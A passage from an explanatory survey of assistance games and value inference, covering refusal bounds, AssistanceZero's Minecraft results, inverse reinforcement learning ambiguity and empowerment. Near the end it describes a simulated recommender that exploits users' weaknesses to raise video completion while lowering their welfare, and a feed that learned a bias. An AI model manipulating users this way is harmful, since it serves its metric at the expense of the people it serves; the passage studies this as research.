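If *a* suited the principal's goal, the principal would have accepted it, so the refusal removes every goal that *a* suits from the list. The remaining goals don't overlap with those, so R + A ≤ L. *b* must suit all the remaining goals, so R ≤ B. B ≤ A because the assistant offered the action with the highest total. Together, these give 2R ≤ R + A ≤ L, so each refusal at least halves the probability left on the list.

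The goals on the list start with a total probability of 1, so after n refusals their total is at most 1/2ⁿ. The true goal g never leaves the list, so p(g) ≤ 1/2ⁿ, or n ≤ log₂(1/p(g)). Averaging this limit over all the goals, weighted by their probabilities, gives the entropy.

With 16 equally likely folders, the principal refuses at most log₂ 16 = 4 offers, however many clicks the task takes. With four folders of probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the limits are 1, 2, 3 and 3 refusals, so the average number of refusals is at most 1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + 3/8 = 1.75.

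No rule could do much better in general. Suppose the 16 folders are at the bottom of a tree in which each folder above them contains two others. At each of the four levels, any offer has an even chance of being wrong, so every assistant averages two refusals. Similarly, for some problems with N goals, every assistant averages at least log₂(N)/2 refusals, half of what the rule guarantees. Fern and colleagues left open whether a better rule or a better proof could close this gap.

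### The cost of a wrong prior

If the assistant uses a prior q when the true probabilities are p, the same argument shows that there are at most log₂(1/q(g)) refusals for goal g. The average number of refusals is then at most the entropy of p plus the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* of q from p, a measure of how far one distribution is from another.

In the example with four folders, the limit rises from 1.75 to 2 if the assistant treats the folders as equally likely, and to 2.625 if it has their probabilities in reverse order. Both increases are small. An assistant that knows nothing about the odds can use equal probabilities, and with N goals it will never have more than log₂ N offers refused.

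But if q gives the true goal zero probability, there is no limit. The assistant may rule out every goal on its list and have nothing left to guide it. Including the right goal on the list therefore matters much more than assigning accurate probabilities.

### Finding the best policy is hard

The rule has a good guarantee, but it isn't always the best policy, and finding the best one can be extremely hard. In the hidden-goal model, deciding whether some assistant policy reaches a given expected reward is *PSPACE-complete*. This means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the problem's size, and nobody knows a fast way to solve it.

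The proof turns a logic puzzle into a hidden-goal problem. The puzzle has a list of conditions, each involving several true-or-false variables. The principal sets some variables by tossing a coin, and the assistant sets others between tosses. The hidden goal is one of the conditions, and the assistant gets a reward of 1 if that condition ends up true. It can be sure of the reward only if it can satisfy every condition however the coin lands. Deciding whether it can is a standard PSPACE-complete problem.

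Fern and colleagues call these cases "quite pathological", since the principal's actions reveal practically nothing about the goal until it is too late. Usually a person's actions reveal the goal earlier, as when someone who wants an omelette reaches for the eggs. The helper-action model is also PSPACE-complete in general, but the simple rule is exactly optimal in that model if each goal allows the principal only one acceptable action in each state.

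### Tests on doors, recipes and folders

For tasks in which a wrong action can do harm, Fern and colleagues use the full Bayesian belief. They score each action by the formula

sum over all goals g of (belief in g) × Q_g(action)

where Q_g is the total reward the assistant could expect if it took the action and then did whatever was best for g. When the goal is very uncertain, doing nothing often gets the highest score. Their behaviour model starts out close to the Boltzmann model and then adapts to the particular person.

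Twelve computer science graduate students tried the assistant in two games. In one, they crossed a 7-by-7 grid to fetch something and had to open a door before every step, while the assistant tried to open the right door for them. Two versions of the assistant saved 55 and 51 per cent of the actions an ideal player would have needed without help. Opening doors at random would have saved 25 per cent, and an assistant that was given the goal would have saved 78 per cent. The assistant still saved about 50 per cent when participants took roundabout routes.

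In the other game, participants cooked one of eight recipes, and the assistant saved 64 and 54 per cent. This result is more impressive because the cooks couldn't simply ignore a wrong action. The more cautious version, which waited until it was nearly certain of the recipe, saved less.

The test closest to ordinary office work gave a smaller gain. Fern and colleagues took 810 recorded requests to open or save files among 226 folders and simulated a user who accepted any suggestion that shortened the path. The user needed 1.37 clicks on average with an existing program, which predicted the folder once from past habits, and 1.23 with their assistant. Most of that gain depended on considering folders the user had never opened, because revising the suggestions after each click without that change only lowered the average to 1.34. The Windows default took about 2.6 clicks, so knowing the user's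 habits mattered far more here than interpreting their latest click.

### Why the belief is enough

In an assistance game, unlike in the hidden-goal model, the principal may adapt to what the assistant believes, so it is less obvious why the assistant can keep only its belief and forget the history. When two players both have private information, each may need to remember the full history to judge what the other knows.

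Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoid this problem by imagining a coordinator who sees everything that both players see, except θ. Each round, the coordinator gives the assistant an action and gives the principal a rule that covers every value of θ, such as "make two paperclips if θ is above 0.5, and two staples otherwise". The principal then applies the rule to their own θ. The coordinator can reproduce any pair of policies this way, so the best coordinator does as well as the best pair.

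The coordinator is a single decision-maker, and only θ is hidden from it. The current state and the probability of each value of θ therefore determine the odds of everything that can happen next, so the rest of the history is irrelevant. The coordinator also has no information that the assistant lacks, so they have the same belief about θ.

This makes the problem exponentially easier than a general game in which both players have secrets, but it can still be very hard. With three moves and 100 values of θ, the coordinator has 3¹⁰⁰ possible instructions for the principal in each round, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷.

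The argument also requires the coordinator to know its own instructions. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac stress that the assistant's belief depends on the principal's whole policy, including what the principal would have done under other values of θ, so the same two staples imply an average θ of 1/4 from one principal and 1/6 from another. A real assistant and a real person have no coordinator, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that programming both to follow one plan is infeasible.

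People also have hidden traits other than θ. When Laidlaw and colleagues trained models to predict the moves of Minecraft players, a model with memory of earlier moves did better than one with its memory layers removed (cross-entropy 1.89 versus 2.13). They suggest that memory lets the model detect differences in skill between players. If people differ in such ways, a belief about θ alone no longer fully summarizes the past.

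### Acting alone on an average

Sometimes the principal gives a demonstration and then leaves the assistant to work alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, once alone, the assistant should act as though θ equaled its average under the assistant's belief.

The assistant gets no further evidence about θ in this phase. Any policy it chooses will therefore lead to the same actions and states, with the same probabilities, whatever the true θ is. Only the reward for them differs. If the reward is linear in θ, as in the office-supplies game, it follows that

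average over θ of (expected total reward under θ) = expected total reward under the average θ

The assistant's goal is to maximise the left side. The right side is the objective of an ordinary planning problem with a known θ, so the assistant can solve that problem instead.

If the reward isn't linear in θ, the assistant has to average the rewards, not θ itself. Suppose θ is the floor someone wants to reach in a lift, either 1 or 9 with equal probability, and the reward is 1 for the right floor and 0 otherwise. The average θ is 5, which is never the right floor. The average reward is 1/2 for floor 1, 1/2 for floor 9 and 0 for floor 5, so the assistant should pick 1 or 9.

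If the principal stays around, this method is too pessimistic because it assumes that the assistant will never learn anything more. The scoring formula from the door and kitchen games is too optimistic because it assumes that the assistant will know the goal after its next action. Under either assumption, the assistant has no reason to ask a question or act just to see how the principal responds. To value information properly, it has to plan for how its belief may change.

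The benefit of planning ahead varies. When Fern and colleagues let their assistant look up to three steps ahead in the door game, its savings with simulated players rose from 54 to 62 per cent, but each decision took about 80 times as long. In the kitchen, looking ahead made almost no difference.

### AssistanceZero and the Minecraft houses

The Minecraft task is a far harder test than earlier assistance games, which had fewer than 20 possible goals. The entropy bound doesn't apply to it, since a wrong block does harm: each correct change to a block adds 1 to the score and each wrong one subtracts 1. Even if the bound did apply, it would allow about 1,300 refusals for 10⁴⁰⁰ equally likely blueprints, while a simulated builder working alone places or breaks only about 245 blocks. Real houses have regular walls and roofs, though, so an assistant can predict much of a house from the rest of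 it.

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a popular method of learning by trial and error. Working with a simulated builder, the assistant built none of the house. Most of its early blocks were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. The best of many variants built 7 per cent of the house. When they also trained this variant to predict the blueprint, it built 3 per cent, so predicting the goal was not enough by itself.

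Their own method, AssistanceZero, uses the predictions to plan. It extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by searching through possible future moves. AlphaZero can search because it knows the rules of the game. The Minecraft assistant knows neither what the builder will do next nor whether a block is correct, as both depend on θ. AssistanceZero therefore trains a neural network that takes in the history of states and actions and produces four outputs:

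- a probability for each of the assistant's possible actions
- an estimate of the total future reward
- for each location, the probability of each type of block in the finished house
- a probability for each action the builder might take next

To choose an action, the assistant simulates many possible futures. In each one, it picks an action that looks promising or that it has rarely tried, draws the builder's response from the network's predictions, and estimates the reward. For example, if the network predicts a 70 per cent chance that an empty location should contain brick, the expected reward for placing brick there is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Each simulation stops when it reaches a situation the search hasn't covered yet, and the network estimates the remaining reward from there. The assistant favours the actions that the search tried most often.

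The network also updates its predicted house after each simulated response from the builder, so the search, unlike the simpler methods, can account for what the assistant might learn.

All of this training takes place in simulation. The simulator has access to the blueprint, so it can correct the network's predictions of θ and calculate the true reward. The finished assistant receives neither the corrections nor the reward.

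With the same simulated builder, this assistant built 27 per cent of the house and cut the builder's actions from 200 to 158. Turning off the search after training made no difference, because by then the network could choose a good action directly from the history. The deployed assistant has therefore learned to respond to actions, and explicit reasoning about θ matters mainly during training. In a separate comparison, a version without memory built nothing useful, which suggests that the assistant needs to gather evidence over many moves.

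### How well it helps people

Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight simulated builders, each serving as the assistant's behaviour model. Builders trained only to maximise reward produced the worst assistants. Those trained only to imitate people worked too slowly, apparently because small errors accumulated. The most useful builders combined imitation with search, and one of them completed 75 per cent of a house in ten minutes, compared with 80 per cent for people.

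They used that builder to compare AssistanceZero with assistants trained by imitation. One learned to predict builders' moves without seeing the blueprint, much as a code-completion tool predicts a programmer's next line. Another started from that predictive model and then learned to copy an expert human assistant.

| Assistant | House completed | Builder's actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
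| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the builder | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Copies a human assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The comparison puts copying at a slight disadvantage because the expert had assisted in only nine recorded episodes. Laidlaw and colleagues also didn't test reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way to train chatbots on people's ratings, because it didn't fit the task easily. So the table is good evidence that planning under uncertainty works in this game, but not that it would beat the way companies train chatbots.

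They then tested the assistants with 16 people. Each participant built the same house five times, once for practice and then, in random order, alone, with the copying assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human. Participants rated the helpfulness of the copying assistant 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the human 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed by how it handled corrections. If it had built something wrong and the participant broke one or two of the blocks, it would break the rest.

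This is the best evidence so far that an assistant can infer a complicated goal from real people's actions and use it to help them. The task made inference easier, though, because every participant had a blueprint on the screen and knew exactly what they wanted.

### Successors since 2025

Newer work applies the same idea to goals that nobody can list in advance. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues treat a conversation as an assistance game that either side can end, with a reward that depends on whether the final result meets the user's intent. Their assistant plans using a fixed model of the user, but the simulated users in their tests behave differently from that model, which is a fairer test than giving the assistant a perfect model.

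*Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) addresses a similar problem for people who steer robots. It uses a *particle filter*, a method that keeps a limited sample of candidates and reweights them as evidence comes in, so the assistant doesn't need a complete list of goals. The closest earlier system, CASPER, has a vision-language model guess which object the operator wants and what they want to do with it. After confirmation, the robot finishes the task by itself.

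*MindZero* (2026) examines when to act on a guess, using a helper that watches someone who wants to put two particular blocks together. If the helper waits too long, little is left to do, but if it commits too early, it may work towards the wrong goal and have to change course. Suppose that help towards the right goal saves S steps and help towards the wrong one wastes C. Helping is then better than doing nothing only if the helper's confidence in its guess is above C ÷ (S + C). This threshold is 50 per cent if S and C are equal, and 75 per cent if a wrong guess wastes three times as many steps as a right one saves. In the helper-action model, C is zero, so any guess is worth making.

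The assistant in *More Than Irrational* (2025) also estimates what the user currently believes and how limited their memory and reasoning are. It can then offer a hint about what to do, offer a reminder, or leave the user alone.

### What the assistant has to be given

An assistant that infers values doesn't need to see any rewards while it helps, unlike one that learns a response to each move by trial and error. But it does need to know how θ determines the reward, and it needs a set of possible values, a prior over them and a behaviour model.

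The set of candidate values is the hardest of these to repair later, because a value with a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the principal does. Fern and colleagues say it is unclear how an assistant could learn the set of goals from experience, since it observes states and actions directly but never goals. Having a language model propose candidates makes the set much larger, but the right value may still be missing.

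A Boltzmann model of behaviour can give misleading probabilities when it counts slight variations of an action separately. Suppose a builder can place a block on the side or on top, and both are equally good. The model gives each a probability of 1/2. But if the software counts nine slightly different ways to place the block on the side and one way to place it on top, the model gives the side a probability of 9/10, although nothing about the builder has changed. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac avoid this by treating equivalent placements as a single action.

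Fitting a behaviour model to real people also takes data. Fern and colleagues could record which goal the person had reached at the end of each episode, and Laidlaw and colleagues gave their players the blueprints, so in both cases the researchers knew θ while they were learning how it affects behaviour. This is easy to arrange when θ is a folder or a Minecraft house, but nobody has a record of a person's actual values to compare with their actions.

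## The case that actions do not reveal values without added assumptions

Without such a record, an assistant can't check the behaviour model it uses to interpret its principal's actions. Critics of value inference think this is worse than a shortage of data, because even an assistant that could predict everything its principal will do might not know what the principal wants.

Even if an assistant knows that its principal is rational, many rewards may explain the same behaviour. Watching the principal in more situations usually helps in that case, but it may not help at all if the assistant doesn't know how rational the principal is.

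### Many rewards fit a rational principal

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out the ambiguity when they introduced inverse reinforcement learning in 2000. Suppose a principal doesn't care what happens, so the reward is the same everywhere. Every way of behaving is then optimal, so a constant reward explains any behaviour the assistant might see.

A less trivial example is a commuter who can go home by a 20-minute tram that passes a bookshop or a 30-minute bus that doesn't. She always takes the tram. Suppose each minute of travel is worth −1 to her and passing the bookshop is worth b, where b is between 0 and 32. The tram is worth b − 20 and the bus −30, so the tram is better for every possible b. The assistant therefore can't learn from her choice whether she likes the bookshop.

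Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate Ng and Russell's general result. If each state of the world has its own reward, and R is the list of these rewards, the observed behaviour π is optimal exactly when, for every action *a*,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

P_π and P_a are tables of the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state when the principal acts as observed and when it takes action *a* instead, respectively. I is the identity matrix, and γ shrinks later rewards as before. (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the total future reward expected from each state if the principal keeps acting as observed. The formula requires that switching to *a* for one step never leads to a higher expected future reward, whatever the current state. It is linear in R, so observing a behaviour gives the assistant a set of linear inequalities,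 and any R that satisfies them all remains possible, including R = 0, which satisfies them for every behaviour.

### What more situations can settle

If roadworks slow the tram to 46 minutes, the commuter will keep taking it only if b is above 16. Observing that choice halves the range of possible values for b, and five well-chosen timetables would determine b to within a minute. Amin and Singh prove more generally that a learner that can set the transition probabilities freely needs only a logarithmic number of experiments to learn everything about the reward that behaviour can reveal. If the learner has to pick from a fixed list of environments, a simple greedy rule for choosing the next one is close to optimal.

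With a noisily rational principal, the assistant can also learn from how often each choice occurs, which reflects how much better one option is than another. Behaviour in one environment still isn't enough to identify the principal's reward. Suppose we add 5 to the reward for walking through a certain door into the kitchen and subtract 5 for walking out again. Ignoring discounting, anyone who starts and finishes outside the kitchen gets the same total as before by every route, so their behaviour stays the same. But if builders rearrange the house so that the door opens on to the garden instead, the principal can gain the 5 without losing it again, and the two rewards lead to different behaviour.

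*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) gives an exact condition for two environments to rule out all adjustments of this kind, and concludes that two are typically enough. The condition fails if an adjustment that cancels out in one environment changes each reward by the same amount as an adjustment that cancels out in the other, unless both simply add the same amount to every reward. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) suggests that the observations could all come from one person whose environment changes, provided the person adapts and the reward stays fixed.

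No experiment can remove all ambiguity about a principal's rewards. Amin and Singh show that multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, never changes which behaviour is optimal. Rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) in four states lead to the same behaviour as (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) in any environment. They regard this as a choice of units, like counting in cents or dollars. Experiments also can't rule out a constant reward, which makes all behaviour optimal, so they only ask a learner to identify the reward of a principal who prefers some states to others.

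An ordinary assistant can't change someone's environment, for example by rerouting trams, to find out what they like, so it may never see the situations that would resolve the ambiguity about their values. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) similarly argues that ambiguity remains in the assistance game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues because, although the principal can actively teach the assistant, both stay in a single environment.

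### When the principal's rationality is also unknown

All these results assume that the principal either chooses well or errs in ways the assistant already knows. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They treat behaviour as the product of a reward and a *planner*, a rule that turns the reward into behaviour and includes all of the person's good sense, biases and mistakes. The planner does the same job as a behaviour model, but the assistant now has to infer it. To make the problem as easy as possible, they assume the assistant already knows what the person would do in every situation.

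Take a person who chooses between coffee and tea and always has coffee. There are two possible preferences (leaving out indifference) and four possible planners, which makes eight combinations:

| Planner | Drinks this if coffee is preferred | Drinks this if tea is preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the better drink | Coffee | Tea |
| Picks the worse drink | Tea | Coffee |
| Always picks coffee | Coffee | Coffee |
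| Always picks tea | Tea | Tea |

Four of the eight combinations lead to coffee, two with a preference for coffee and two with a preference for tea. If an assistant starts out considering all eight equally likely, seeing the person choose coffee will teach it something about the planner, but it will still consider the two preferences equally likely.

Suppose the assistant instead starts out 97 per cent sure that the person picks the better drink, with 1 per cent on each of the other planners. After one coffee, it is 98 per cent sure that the person prefers coffee, and nearly all of that confidence comes from its assumption about planners. A thousand more mornings of coffee leave it at 98 per cent, because every explanation consistent with the first morning predicts coffee on all the others.

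More generally, for any behaviour and any reward, some planner maps that reward to that behaviour, because a planner can output the same behaviour whatever the reward. If a rational planner with reward R fits the behaviour, so does an anti-rational planner with reward −R, because the worst choice under −R is the best choice under R.

This is why new environments no longer help. A second commuter who hates bookshops, loves long journeys and always picks the route she considers worst would take the same tram as the first commuter under every possible timetable. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of David Hume's point that no description of what is implies what ought to be. Inferring what people would want done from what they do requires an added premise.

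### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

The explanation that the commuter is anti-rational is silly, and the natural response is to prefer simpler explanations, as scientists do whenever many theories fit the same data. Armstrong and Mindermann test this preference using *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something.

Running a planner on a reward produces behaviour, so any such pair that fits a person's behaviour is a program for it. The shortest pair therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour. Three pairs come close to this minimum length. The first treats that shortest program as a planner that ignores its input and adds a reward of zero, which takes only a few extra symbols. The second gives a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, with a planner that chooses the largest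 immediate reward. The third puts a minus sign on both parts of the second. None of the three rewards resembles what we would call the person's values.

A person's behaviour can be described by a reward, which represents their values, and a planner, which represents how they act on those values, including their biases. If we take the description that seems most sensible and negate both the reward and the planner's response to it, the new pair predicts exactly the same behaviour and is about as short as the original.

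Descriptions that are "about as short" as each other can still differ slightly in length, and small differences could matter a lot. A prior that halves the probability for each extra bit turns a 10-bit difference into odds of about 1,000 to 1. But these differences depend on the programming language. In most languages, "pick the largest" and "pick the smallest" are equally short commands, and it would be odd if our conclusion about whether somebody likes bookshops depended on which one needed an extra character. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that one could invent a language in which the sensible pair is the shortest, and that nobody has settled which languages count as reasonable. They also consider measures that count running time as well as length, but these don't remove the problem.

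They also claim that the sensible pair is much longer than the silly ones, but their case for this is weaker, and they label it a conjecture. A full account of someone's biases has to contain many numbers. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account of bias would have to include that difference. People also disagree about what is rational, both between and within cultures, and sometimes change their minds in response to arguments. So choosing one account seems to require information that the behaviour doesn't contain. This is plausible, but the argument about R and −R doesn't depend on it.

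### The cost of choosing the wrong explanation

Suppose the assistant pours the drink, and the person's reward is 1 for the drink they prefer and −1 for the other. An assistant that knows the preference always gets a reward of 1, so pouring coffee has a regret of 0 if the person prefers coffee and 2 if they prefer tea. Tossing a coin has an expected regret of 1 either way, which is half the maximum and the lowest any policy can guarantee.

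The general version, which Armstrong and Mindermann take from Tom Everitt and colleagues, has a short proof. Among the possible rewards, let R be the one with the largest gap, D, between the best and worst outcomes the assistant could produce. Whatever the assistant does, it falls short of the best outcome under R by some amount x, so it beats the worst by D − x. Under −R, the worst outcome becomes the best, so the assistant falls short by D − x. Either x or D − x is at least D/2, so an assistant that can rule out neither R nor −R can't rule out losing at least half as much as the worst possible assistant.

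This is a worst case. With the 98 per cent belief from before, pouring coffee has an expected regret of only 0.02 × 2 = 0.04, and most people would be happy with that assistant. The theorem is a problem only for an assistant that has no view on how people choose. But an assistant that has such a view must have got it from something other than the behaviour.

### The smart pantry

Few people are anti-rational in everything they do, but many eat more crisps than they want to. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) applies the argument to this kind of everyday behaviour, using the example of a pantry that tracks what its owner eats and orders more of it. The pantry reliably reorders milk and finds new foods that the owner likes. But the owner also can't resist Doritos, and used to manage this by buying only a few small bags. Because every bag gets eaten, the pantry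 orders bigger bags, and then more of them.

The pantry predicts eating very well, but its maker wanted it to learn preferences. Kleinberg and colleagues call this an *inversion problem*, their term for any task in which the goal depends on a mental state that the behavioural data don't measure directly. More data would improve the prediction of how fast a bag will disappear without showing whether the owner is glad about it. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, one explanation of the eating is a rational planner with a reward for eating lots of crisps, and another is a planner that eats whatever is within reach, with a reward for eating few. The owner's choice of small bags was evidence for the second explanation, but that evidence stops once the pantry takes over the shopping.

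One real example comes from an audit of Facebook. Its main feed ranked posts lower when they came from friends of another race or religion, even after the researchers accounted for how much users said they wanted to see the posts. The tool that suggests new friends didn't show this pattern, and people seem to choose friends more deliberately than they scroll. In a laboratory version, time pressure appeared to increase the bias. These results are decent evidence that the feed had learned a bias its users wouldn't endorse, although the comparison assumes that what users say is a better guide to what they want than how they act.

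Kleinberg and colleagues propose measuring several behaviours that differ in how automatic they are. Clicking on a post takes no thought, while reading an article to the end or commenting takes more. When these measures conflict, an assistant should be suspicious of the clicks. They also propose surveying a small sample of users about what they want, learning how the answers relate to behaviour, and applying the result to similar people. For example, a survey might show that 50-year-olds regret eating more than a handful of Doritos a week and that teenage athletes mostly don't.

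Even the most deliberate behaviour on record is still partly automatic, so inferring a fully considered choice from it requires extrapolation. A straight line and a curve that flattens out may fit the recorded behaviour equally well but give different predictions for that choice. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore want psychologists to write quantitative models instead of reporting findings like "haste increases stereotyping". They know of no established method for combining such models with machine learning. Partial corrections can still be useful. Search engines improved their rankings by accounting for people's tendency to click on results near the top, without a full theory of the searcher's mind.

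### Does the assistant need to know the difference?

Defenders of value inference can reply that an assistant doesn't need to know the exact reward, as long as it can distinguish rewards that call for different help. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) formalizes this point. Ambiguity does no harm if all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same outcome in the task at hand. This is the same as the matching condition for action-conditioned policies, except that it is based on everything the assistant has observed instead of a single move.

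The reply works well for a rational principal. Changing the units of the reward doesn't change which help is best, unless the assistant must weigh the principal's reward against something measured separately, such as a loss to somebody else. The assistant can also safely ignore the possibility of a constant reward, because all help is equally good for a principal who doesn't care. As long as the commuter stays in her town, the assistant should buy her a tram ticket whatever b is.

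It works less well once she moves. Suppose her new city has a 25-minute metro and a 40-minute tram that passes a bookshop. The tram is better only if b is above 15. If the assistant considers every b between 0 and 32 equally likely, the average is 16, so it picks the tram by a margin of one minute. A commuter with no interest in books then loses 15 minutes on every trip. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that such ambiguity can remain even with infinite data, so one has to ask how much each application can tolerate. The main reason to infer values was that they carry over to new tools and places, but ambiguity that was harmless in the old setting can lead to bad choices in a new one.

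The reply has little force if the planner is unknown, because R and −R then fit the same behaviour and call for opposite help whenever help makes any difference. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) defines ambiguity relative to a behaviour model. Two rewards are indistinguishable to a learner if and only if the model produces the same behaviour from both. Without a model, the learner can't distinguish any two rewards.

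Anti-rational people are surely rare, so the expected loss from ignoring them is small, but this is an assumption about planners that no amount of behaviour supports by itself. An assistant could also stop trying to infer values and imitate the person instead, as Abbeel and Ng propose. Their guarantee doesn't require the demonstrator to be rational, but the assistant would copy any bad habits too. An assistant that observes rewards directly can avoid the problem, as it could with the principal who mixed up the machines. But if the reward comes from a person pressing a button, this requires assuming that people press it when they are pleased.

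Armstrong and Mindermann describe a case that is hard for every version of the reply. A company shows people a manipulative advert, and they buy the product. They may now like it, or the advert may have overridden what they want. Both explanations fit everything people did before the advert and everything they do after it. An assistant deciding whether to show the advert, or whether to use stronger forms of persuasion, needs to know which is true.

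### What the missing assumptions could rest on

Psychology can supply some of the assumptions needed to infer values from actions. *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of people in New York who had received a court summons for a minor offence. In one analysis, 47 per cent failed to appear. The courts assumed that these people wanted to skip court and threatened them with arrest. Researchers suspected that many hadn't understood the form, so they redesigned it with the time and place near the top. Failures to appear fell by 7 percentage points, or about 15 per cent of the original rate.

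This is about as clear as evidence on a planner gets. It still assumes that moving a date up the page helps people act on their wishes without changing those wishes. Hardly anybody would dispute that assumption, but it doesn't come from the court records. The study also doesn't show what the people who still stayed away wanted.

Examining how someone decides can also help. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a very strong poker hand that only one unlikely holding could beat. Bob is betting confidently, and she calls. She may want money and be going by the odds. Or she may want Bob to win, because she hopes to seduce him, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. These goals are opposites here, but calling is rational for both. If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether it estimates its chance of winning from the cards or from Bob's manner,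 and whether it calls when that chance is above or below 50 per cent. We would still have to assume that a variable named "probability of winning" actually represents that probability. Neuroscience faces a harder version of this problem, because brains have no variable names.

Ludwig and colleagues propose reflective judgement as the standard. They compare the choice a person makes, D, with the choice the person would make after thinking carefully about all the information available at the time, D*. The error is D − D*. Someone who saves 3 per cent of their salary may want to save 3 per cent, with no error, or 10 per cent, with an error of −7 percentage points, and the payroll record is the same in both cases. Economists who rely on revealed preferences assume the error is zero. Those who change the default for everybody assume it has the same sign for everyone, and standard recommender systems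 are built on the assumption that it averages zero.

They borrow the term *reflective equilibrium* for D* from the philosopher John Rawls. To measure it, they suggest giving a small sample of people new information and new ways of framing the decision, and seeing who changes their mind. A choice that survives is more likely to be a considered one. They call this test imperfect. One reason is that somebody who always picks coffee, whatever they prefer, would pass it every time, so stability is good evidence only about people whose choices respond to reasons.

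Each of these routes needs a premise about what counts as choosing well, so Armstrong and Mindermann recommend openly stating such premises, which they call *normative assumptions*. People must already share many of them, because we constantly judge one another's wishes and mistakes and often agree. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) gives some examples. A person who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, which is bad. When somebody's moral values conflict with their tastes, the moral values should win. The anger example is so obvious that a programmer might build it in without noticing, but a principal could reject the rule about morals and tastes. Gorman and Armstrong think a complete list would be far too long to write by hand, so they compare the assumptions to labelled examples that guide a learner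 through mostly unlabelled data.

### The danger of learning only the mistakes

Gorman and Armstrong also warn that a model of people's irrationality is dangerous in the wrong system. They simulate a recommender that picks one of 1,000 videos for a user each day and tries to get the user to watch to the end. Five numbers describe how a video matches the user's preferences and another five how well its tricks, such as cliffhangers, work on that user. The probability that the user finishes the video is

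exp(−d_R² − d_p²)

where d_R measures the mismatch with the user's preferences and d_p the mismatch with the user's weaknesses. The user's own reward is 10 − 100d_R², compared with doing something else, so watching a poorly matched video is worse than not watching.

A recommender with full information about its users got them to finish about 77 per cent of the videos but left them with an average reward of about −2.4. One that always chose the video closest to the user's preferences got them to finish only 46 per cent, with an average reward of about +3. Among recommenders that had partial information and optimized for completed videos, the one with information only about preferences did the least harm. The one with information only about weaknesses initially exploited those weaknesses as much as possible. As each learned the rest from experience, its results converged on those of the fully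 informed recommender.

The result goes in this direction because the set-up makes tricks help the recommender and do nothing for the user. The harm also comes from the recommender having a different goal from the user. Gorman and Armstrong reply that an assistant under development doesn't have the right goal yet either, since its programmers are still correcting their assumptions about what people value. They conclude that it is better to learn values directly than to learn biases first and deduce values from behaviour.

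That advice is in tension with the plan by Kleinberg and colleagues to solve inversion problems by modelling people's biases in more detail. Their plan looks safe because they assume that the pantry's maker profits only if owners are happy with it in the long run. Such a maker would use a model of temptation to order fewer crisps, but a company that sells crisps could use the same model to decide when to offer more.

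## The case for increasing what the principal can do

An assistant can try to give its principal more control over what happens next without inferring what the principal wants. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that operates four doors around a person who wants to go through door C. If the robot tries to infer the person's goal and settles on door B, the person is stuck. If it instead tries to widen the range of places the person can reach, it opens both B and C. It has no reason to open A, which is too small for the person, or D, which leads to the same place as C.

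An assistant can give its principal more control without explaining the principal's behaviour, so it doesn't matter that many reward functions would fit that behaviour. But someone has to define control precisely enough for a machine to increase it, and more control by that definition may not be what the principal needs.

### Measuring influence in bits

The usual definition is *empowerment*, which Alexander Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005. It is based on the *mutual information* between a person's action A and a later state of the world S:

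I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

H(S) is the entropy of S, or how uncertain an observer is about the later state. H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows the action. Empowerment is the largest value of I(A; S) over all the ways the person could choose actions.

Suppose a person stands in a hall and picks a room to go to. If they choose evenly among the rooms, the calculation is short:

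| Where the person's actions lead | Uncertainty before knowing the action | Uncertainty after | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same room | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Either of two rooms, reliably | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Any of four rooms, reliably | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Four rooms, but a faulty lift picks one at random | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Two rooms, with a 10 per cent chance of the wrong one | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

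When the effect of each action is certain, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes the person can choose between. The faulty lift scores zero because the person can't influence which floor they reach, even though they could end up on any of them.

A person who can reach four rooms but always goes to the kitchen still has 2 bits of empowerment, because empowerment measures what they could do. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis et al., 2024) instead uses *effective empowerment*, the mutual information under the person's actual behaviour. This is zero for someone who always goes to the kitchen, because an observer who already expects the kitchen learns nothing from the action.

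### Training an assistant to increase influence

The assistant's objective in their method is

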